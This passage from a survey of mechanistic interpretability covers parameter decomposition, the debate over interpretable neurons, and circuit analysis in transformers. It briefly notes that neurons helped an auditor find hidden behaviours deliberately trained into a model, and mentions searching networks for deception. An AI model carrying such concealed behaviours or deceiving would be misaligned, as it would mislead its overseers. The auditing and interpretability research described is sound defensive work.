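The split (2, 0) and (0, −1) also adds up to the original weights, but both parts contribute to both answers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gave three criteria for choosing between such splits. The parts must add up to the network's weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. The first split is better by the second criterion.

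Their method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and they had not applied it beyond toy models. Bushnaq and Braun (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation. They divided each weight matrix into simple parts that each read one direction in the incoming activations and write one direction in the output. They also trained a function to estimate how much each part matters for a given input. The new method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately than the old one. In these models, parameter decomposition can find mechanisms even if they use features in superposition or don't line up with neurons, heads or layers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers.

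The 2026 version, which Bushnaq and colleagues call VPD, adds a harder test. If a part doesn't matter for an input, switching it off should change nothing, whatever happens to the other unneeded parts. Suppose one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so they would both pass as unneeded in a simple test. Removing only one changes the output, which shows that both matter. Because there are too many combinations to try them all, VPD searches during training for the ones that change the output most.

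The test also discourages splitting. If a decomposition divided one real mechanism into twenty specialised copies and marked only one as needed, switching some of the others back on would make the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of parts available to VPD from half to four times the normal number, it always used 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders used more entries when more were available.

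They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 did anything, and processing a token required 205 on average. Some parts in the attention layers spanned more than one attention head. For example, several heads in one layer attended to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between one pair of parts destroyed this behaviour in all of them. An explanation that treated each head as a unit would have described the same mechanism several times.

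The decomposition is far from complete. With all of VPD's parts switched on, the model performed as well as it had after 82 percent of its training. With only the parts that mattered for each token, it performed at best as well as it had after about 12 percent. Longer searches for damaging combinations of parts also made its predictions much worse. Their difference from the original model's predictions, on a standard measure, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches is undesirable, but they accept that the decomposition is not robust to the longer ones.

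VPD also builds in part of what a reductionist wants to show. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input, and they train the parts to be few and simple, so it isn't surprising that the method finds sparse parts. So far those parts reproduce the model only roughly, which is the more informative result.

### Larger models

The team announced that their approach was "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026), but a test published in September 2026 suggests otherwise. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger models and compared it with a kind of transcoder and with their own method, ASPD. A language model saw four examples that activated a part and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would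 score 0.20.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

They also removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts, while with VPD it was no more concentrated than chance.

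The researchers who ran this comparison had designed one of the competing methods, and VPD's inventors might have obtained better results from VPD. But the explanation for the failure is plausible. VPD learns largely from changes in the model's final output, a weak signal about one matrix deep inside a large network. ASPD learns from the matrix's own output and uses features of the activations to decide which parts are active.

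That makes ASPD easier to scale, but ASPD omits VPD's tests of whether the parts it treats as unneeded are in fact unneeded. It may also be prone to splitting and absorption, since it chooses its parts with what is essentially a sparse autoencoder. The odd-one-out score measures whether a part's examples look alike, and the "trainers" entry from an untrained network would also pass that test. Researchers can now get readable parts from the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model, but they have tested whether such parts are faithful to the weights mainly in a model about a hundredth of that size.

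### Making the first network easier to read

Researchers wouldn't need a second network if they could train the first one to have understandable parts. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing most neurons to be inactive, but gave up because the active ones still responded to unrelated things.

They explained why using the example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the neuron toward firing for two unrelated features, even though nothing is in superposition.

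More recent work makes the weights sparse instead, so that each neuron has few connections. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that 12 to 31 percent of the weights in such a model have a single short description of what they are for. One would hardly expect that of any individual weight in an ordinary network. Most weights in the sparse model still lack such a description, and a network trained to be sparse may not compute things the way an ordinary one does.

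## Can single neurons be understood after all?

Researchers would not need a second network or special training if the neurons of ordinary networks were already interpretable. In the early 2020s, most of the field stopped believing that they were. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up too soon, and that most neurons in large language models have one role or a few related ones. If they are right, a reductionist can start with the neurons the architecture provides instead of first finding better units.

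### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. It responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and nobody could say what these had in common. *Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described the neuron, and popular accounts such as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* repeated the description.

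*Zoom In* also showed a car detector whose connections spread over neurons that detected dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car among unrelated neurons so that a later layer could recover it. They used this example to introduce superposition.

Another reason for pessimism came from a 2018 experiment in which DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), deleting easily readable neurons, such as those that responded to cats, made little difference to performance, which suggested that these neurons were unimportant. But they could instead have been redundant. If two neurons both detect cats and either is enough, deleting one changes nothing, even though both have a clear role.

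In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started tried to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, wrote a short explanation, and used it to predict the neuron's activations. About 1.7 percent of the neurons counted as interpretable. In the same year, the rater in a study by Bricken and colleagues could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron in their small model.

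### A V shape instead of a cat and a car

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that reinterprets much of this evidence, including his own. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can study most neurons in modern networks directly.

He had seen the images that activate neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show. He decided that it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that bullet-train noses and the corners of pool tables also activate the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames activate it and round shapes inhibit it.

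Almost any two things have something in common, so a unifying label is useful only if it rules something out. This one does, since Hindustan Times reports that the neuron doesn't respond to the face of a dobermann, although the label "animal faces and vehicles" would predict that it does. Somebody who knew only that the neuron responds to cats and cars also would not have predicted its response to the pool table.

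It's less clear that the V shape fully explains the neuron's responses. Head Topics notes that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The neuron might respond to any V, or much more strongly to a V that belongs to a cat. Testing it on plain drawings of Vs would separate these possibilities, much as researchers tested the curve detectors on artificial curves.

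Cammarata also rejects the example of the car among the dog neurons. Storing a feature in superposition is useful only if something later reads it out, and he says that nothing reads that combination. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one. This weakens the original evidence from vision models, but it doesn't affect the toy experiments with the pentagon of features, where the researchers chose the features and could see the network packing them together.

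### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative explanation for neurons that seem to mix concepts. A neuron first detects one pattern, and during training it comes to detect related patterns, then patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

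Two concepts may share a neuron because they rarely occur together, with the pairing otherwise arbitrary (superposition), or because the network treats them as similar (recursive generalization). Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

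The two accounts also differ on how a neuron develops during training. If recursive generalization is correct, each new function should develop from an older one. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He reports that they began responding to things related to what they already detected, rather than to unrelated ones.

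This is the right kind of evidence, though it depends on his judgement of what counts as neighbouring. "Do it yourself" is two reasonable steps from "iy", and enough such steps could connect almost anything. Training can also favour arbitrary mixtures, as Bricken and colleagues showed by calculation for a single on-or-off neuron.

A neuron can have a sensible history and still not have a simple role. Someone who labelled the finished neuron "iy" would fail to predict its response to "do it yourself". The correct description is a short list. A reductionist can accept that if the list stays short and the network uses each item in a regular way.

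### Retraining an old network

The essay's strongest evidence comes from changing InceptionV1's architecture. When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained it with the same size and training data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are now easily interpretable, and that the network is broadly interpretable throughout.

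These changes shouldn't have removed the mixing if a shortage of neurons had caused it, because the new version has no more room than the old one. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, rather than being more mixed, as they should be under superposition. For example, a single neuron for many kinds of car in a smaller version became several neurons for particular kinds in larger ones.

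These results count heavily against superposition as the explanation for this network. They don't show that neural networks in general have readable neurons, since even the people who knew the original InceptionV1 best could not understand its last layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly finds that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, single neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has an old architecture too. On that view, whether a network has readable neurons would depend on how engineers build it.

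### Neurons with two poles

The neurons in most current language models differ from the simple ones described so far. A SwiGLU neuron takes two weighted sums of its input x, called the gate and the up reading, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative number into almost zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is active, and the up reading controls the sign of its activation.

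| Gate | Up reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 |

The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. A strong negative activation adds the same vector with its signs reversed. Researchers can treat positive and negative activations as two poles of the neuron, each with its own typical inputs and effect.

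Multiplying two readings makes the neuron sensitive to context. Raising the up reading by 1 raises the activation by about 3.9 when the gate is 4, and hardly changes it when the gate is −4. This interaction is hard to capture in Simon's table of fixed link strengths, but a simple rule describes it.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata says they found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

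This figure and the 1.7 percent from 2023 don't measure the same thing, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay. Hindustan Times gives a third figure that makes the comparison easier. Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70 percent have one main meaning.

| Model | What researchers counted | Share |
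|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons with an automatic explanation that predicted their activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

GPT-2 XL didn't change between the first two rows, and a sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase. It must come from better tools and a different standard, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. In 2023 a neuron passed only if GPT-4 could find an explanation and predict the activations from it. A neuron with one clear meaning would fail if GPT-4 overlooked that meaning, or if the explanation was correct but too vague for GPT-4 to predict how strongly the neuron would fire.

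Counting poles instead of neurons can also raise the score. Suppose ten neurons each have one job when their activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative. Then all twenty poles have a single job, although none of the ten neurons does. Counting poles is reasonable for gated neurons, because positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the residual stream. It makes little difference for GPT-2 XL's neurons, which have no gate and whose activations can barely go below zero.

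The figures also depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people associated with him. Another responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to respond to unrelated things, because the tool looked only at the preceding words. In many of these cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

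For these reasons, Cammarata cautions against taking his percentages too precisely, and says he kept a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one. In the small samples he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97 percent of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures.

### How much do the strong activations explain?

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claims about language models more systematically. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP layer into many small ones and runs only some of them for each token. They named three results that would have counted against neurons as units of explanation. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might respond strongly to a range of inputs that no short description covers, or they might be impossible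 to describe precisely enough to predict their activations.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on every run of the model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. Since they switched these activations off together, the result also covers cases where weak activations matter only in combination. This is good evidence against the extreme view that every part of a network depends on every other part at every moment.

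The rise may still correspond to a lot of learning, as small errors did with sparse autoencoders. An average could also hide a serious effect on a rare kind of text.

Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does when it activates strongly. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and how later neurons used its output, and grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect was far greater than the others'. The rest had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", so their claim is more modest than the title of Cammarata's essay.

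AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a language model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text, and it was right 95 percent of the time. Random text makes this test fairly easy, even when a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only for Colorado but its description says "American states". If one random passage in a hundred mentions a state, the model would accept every Colorado passage and wrongly accept only 1 percent of the random ones. Passages about Utah would be a harder test, because they fit the description but don't make the neuron fire.

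The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with a language model's token-by-token guesses based on the neuron's description. This undid 73 percent of the increase in loss that a perfect simulation would have undone. A broad label such as "American states" would do worse on this test, because it would switch the neuron on in the wrong places.

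Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. It could hardly have done so if the descriptions were irrelevant. But a neuron might also respond to a second, quite different kind of text that its description doesn't mention.

Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Arora and colleagues used their finding about sparsity to build a method that traces circuits among MLP neurons, using gradients to estimate each neuron's influence. Their claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a circuit can involve few neurons even if not every neuron has a role that can be described in a sentence.

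### What a neuron writes

Researchers have usually labelled neurons by the text that activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) labelled them by what they add to the residual stream. They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The technique comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

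One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to write "John" in response to two unrelated questions. One is about a password-cracking program, which is called John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, and an existing automatic description based on when it fires doesn't mention the name.

Looking at outputs also directly tests whether neurons mix concepts. A neuron always writes a multiple of the same vector. If that vector were the sum of "John" and some unrelated concept, the neuron would write both every time it fired, and later layers would have to handle the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same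 meaning in most of them. This consistency is close to what reductionists mean by a part having a stable role.

The J-lens limits what these figures can show. Gurnee and colleagues describe the representations it finds as a small, privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The lens could miss a second concept that the model never puts into words, and the neuron would then seem more specific to a single concept than it is.

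Shone and Dunlap also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which fits the old connectionist picture of memory spread across a network. Losing a single unit had likewise caused only slightly more errors in Hinton and colleagues' 1986 network. But in Shone and Dunlap's study, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model reached the answer through several readable paths. This suggests that such resilience can come from several parts doing overlapping jobs, each of which a person can describe. It may also partly explain why deleting readable neurons had so little effect in DeepMind's experiments.

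In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders also usually did worse than probes. But adding the neurons' output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model.

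### How strict should the standard be?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Other specialists seem to have been similarly restrained. Thezvi quotes a commenter who noticed that the most excited reactions came from OpenAI staff outside the field, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, called the essay "fine".

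Cammarata answers that it matters little whether we count a neuron with related meanings as one thing or two. He cares about why the meanings share a neuron, because researchers learn nothing from an arbitrary mixture but can learn from a related one what the network treats as similar. This reply works well as a refutation of superposition but less well for predicting what a network will do, since a prediction requires every meaning on the list and the conditions under which each applies. Tigges and colleagues deal with the objection better. They group activations by the circuits involved and then test descriptions against behaviour.

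Nanda's worry that neurons may do something different in combination is harder to answer. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Most pairs presumably never matter, and tracing circuits will reveal some that do. But researchers find circuits by running the model on particular texts, so they could miss a combination that those texts never trigger.

The poorly understood remainder raises a similar problem. In a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, 2 to 4 percent would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. These may not matter to someone who wants to know how the model represents cars, but someone trying to rule out a dangerous behaviour would need a reason to think that it doesn't depend on them.

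Cammarata describes his essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, objected in Head Topics that the findings were unverified and had not been peer reviewed. Goodfire self-published the companion study, and Shone and Dunlap's articles appeared on an Anthropic blog. Arora and colleagues' paper passed peer review for the 2026 ICML conference.

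Goodfire also has money at stake. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, IBTimes UK reports, and Goodfire's *intentional design* describes its aim to develop technology that steers how models train. That technology is easier to sell if networks are readable. This financial interest is a reason for other groups to repeat the audits, especially where a result depends on somebody's judgement that two things are related. It helps that Cammarata has made the retrained InceptionV1 available for anyone to browse.

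### Does mapping everything make each part easier?

Cammarata also argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the others can be. Someone looking for "deception" in an unmapped network starts with a vague concept and a great many unknown neurons. If most of the network were already mapped, they could see which smaller components contribute to deceptive behaviour. He expects larger models to help too, because their neurons are more specialised and therefore easier to recognise.

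Cammarata's claim is about how researchers discover what a part does, so it is not holism, although it sounds like it. The part has its role whether or not anyone has mapped its neighbours. A holist in the sense used here would say there is no such role to discover.

The claim is plausible for a single neuron, because knowing its neighbours would help to settle an argument that the activating images leave open. If neuron 4e:55 got its strongest inputs from detectors for lines at two different slants, that would support the V-shape reading. If its strongest inputs came from one detector for cats' eyes and another for headlights, the V shape would look more like a coincidence.

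But mistakes can spread through a map as well. An AI agent that labels one neuron using its neighbours' labels may repeat their errors and then treat the agreement as confirmation, whereas each clue in a crossword is separate evidence. Researchers could measure how much the map helps by hiding the labels of some well-understood neurons, asking agents to recover them from the labels of their neighbours, and seeing whether accuracy improves as more of the map becomes available. They would need to check the agents' answers against ablations as well as the old labels.

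A map of neurons would also leave out much of a transformer. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, but suggests parameter decomposition for attention and another method for the residual stream. The stream needs separate treatment because neurons share its dimensions. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons write into a stream with 1,600 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap even if each neuron has only one function. Attention heads read from that stream, so researchers still have to separate the overlapping directions to learn what a head has read.

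## Do the parts, put back together, reproduce the behaviour?

Researchers could label every neuron and attention head correctly and still not know whether the labels together account for what the network does. To find out, they choose one behaviour, look for the connected parts that produce it (the circuit), and test whether those parts alone can reproduce it.

### Switching parts off and swapping their outputs

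Recording a network's activations doesn't show which parts produce a behaviour. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to studying the ripples after block letters spelling a word are thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. To show that a part causes a behaviour, a researcher has to change that part, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes.

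Ablation is the simplest such intervention, but setting a part's output to zero can give misleading results. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input, and the biases of later neurons allow for this. The neuron carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero would disrupt the later neurons. Researchers therefore often use mean ablation, which replaces a part's output with its average over a set of inputs, and so removes only the information that varies across the set.

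In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a name, and copy one part's activation from the second run into the first. If the output changes to match the second name, that part carried information about the name.

A part may also act through other parts. Suppose part A adds 1 to the output directly and causes part B to add another 2. Patching A changes the output by 3. Path patching copies A's new value only along chosen connections, so patching the direct connection alone changes the output by 1. Researchers can work backwards from the output through the circuit by repeating this step.

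### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest success is a small transformer that does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this one-layer model, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It eventually answered nearly all the other pairs correctly too.

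The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give a position on a circle, much as language models represent days of the week. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the attention and MLP layers do this using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

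The output weights combine these with the sine and cosine of each possible answer c to give that answer a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. A full turn of the circle returns to the same point, so the network never has to subtract 113.

For addition modulo 7 with k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51 degrees. The numbers 5 and 4 have angles of 257 and 206 degrees, which add to 463. That is the same position as 103 degrees, or two steps, so the answer is 2. The number 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.62, and the remaining numbers score below zero.

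With 113 numbers the steps are much smaller, and for k = 1 the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. The trained network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether this description reproduces the network. They replaced the output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. In another test they kept only ten directions in the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each value of k, and the loss halved. Removing only those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

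For 433 of the 512 single neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency also accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation in each neuron's activations. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent and didn't affect accuracy.

The description does slightly better than the network, so it must leave something out, apparently some minor interference. It still supports all three of the disputed claims: the parts have stable roles, together they reproduce the behaviour, and a reader who knows some trigonometry can follow the account. But the researchers had to do a lot of manual work to explain one circuit in a tiny network. The result may also not apply to every network that does this task, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different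 mechanisms.

Even in small networks, researchers can fail to recognise the parts. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this impression came from analysing multiplication with the frequencies that suit addition.

Modulo 7, for example, the numbers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 are 3 raised to the exponents 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. To multiply 6 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so an exponent of 7 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 3. When researchers analyse the multiplication network in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies matter and the neurons fall into groups by frequency. Someone who had seen only the earlier analysis could easily have taken this network as evidence for holism.

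### Twenty-six heads for one kind of sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text that has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of these sentences, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56.

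A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that do roughly this.

| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and where |
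| S-inhibition heads | Bring this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are switched off |

They found most of these heads by path patching, using sentences with three unrelated names as the second run. They also tested the proposed roles separately. For instance, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

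The description also predicted a mistake. If the model works by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name more likely 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but a false account would probably not have led to them.

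### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three measures of how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour. M is the whole model and C is the circuit, which they run by mean-ablating every head outside it. F is the average difference between the right name's score and the wrong name's.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
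- Minimality: for each part v there should be some set K for which |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large.

Suppose a model has two identical parts, P and Q, and scores 1 if either is working. A circuit containing only P is perfectly faithful, since it also scores 1. The completeness test reveals that Q is missing, because removing P from both the circuit and the model drops the circuit's score to 0 while the model still scores 1.

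Adding Q makes the circuit complete, but P then looks unnecessary, because removing it alone changes nothing. The minimality test avoids this mistake by letting the researcher remove Q first. Removing P after that lowers the score from 1 to 0.

The 26 heads scored 87 percent as high as the whole model. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the model's 3.56, so a close score doesn't show that a circuit includes all the heads the model uses. The score, F, is also an average, so errors on different sentences can cancel out.

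The results on completeness were worse. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads had similar effects on the circuit and the model. But when they searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, they found sets with mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually couldn't interpret them.

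Wang and colleagues also left every MLP layer running when they tested the heads. Switching off any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but switching off all the later ones together destroyed the behaviour. They therefore showed that 26 heads are nearly enough when the MLP layers are working, but they didn't explain what those layers do.

### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues chose one behaviour in advance and examined the heads by hand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) introduced a method that can start from almost any prompt. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a model's MLP layers, then substituted its entries, which they call features, for the MLP neurons to create a replacement model.

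The researchers tested this on an 18-layer language model, using a transcoder with 10 million features, about 88 of which were active for each token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half the test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 percent confident, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure.

A replacement that disagrees this often can't be trusted to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add an error term at every layer, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there, and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model. The local model gives exactly the original output, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

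An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. The strength of a link is the activation of the feature it comes from multiplied by a weight, and the strengths of the links into a feature add up to its total input. If a feature gets 3 from one feature, −1 from another and 2 from an error term, its total input is 4. A researcher can trace the 3 and the −1 further back, but not the 2, because error terms have no incoming links.

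Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then named the capital of Texas.

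The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for "capital", the Texas features hardly changed.

In a further test, they inhibited the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

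But the graph also linked Dallas directly to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes on almost every prompt. As with the identical parts P and Q, such routes make it hard to judge a part's importance by removing it.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features computed the answer's last digit, 5, others estimated its size, and together they raised the probability of 95. The model combined rules of thumb, unlike the modular-addition network, which uses a single procedure. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly identified the features that control the last digit, but it didn't fully predict what the model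 would do without them.

### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves whether they had learned something, so the figure measures how often the method was useful rather than how faithful the graphs were.

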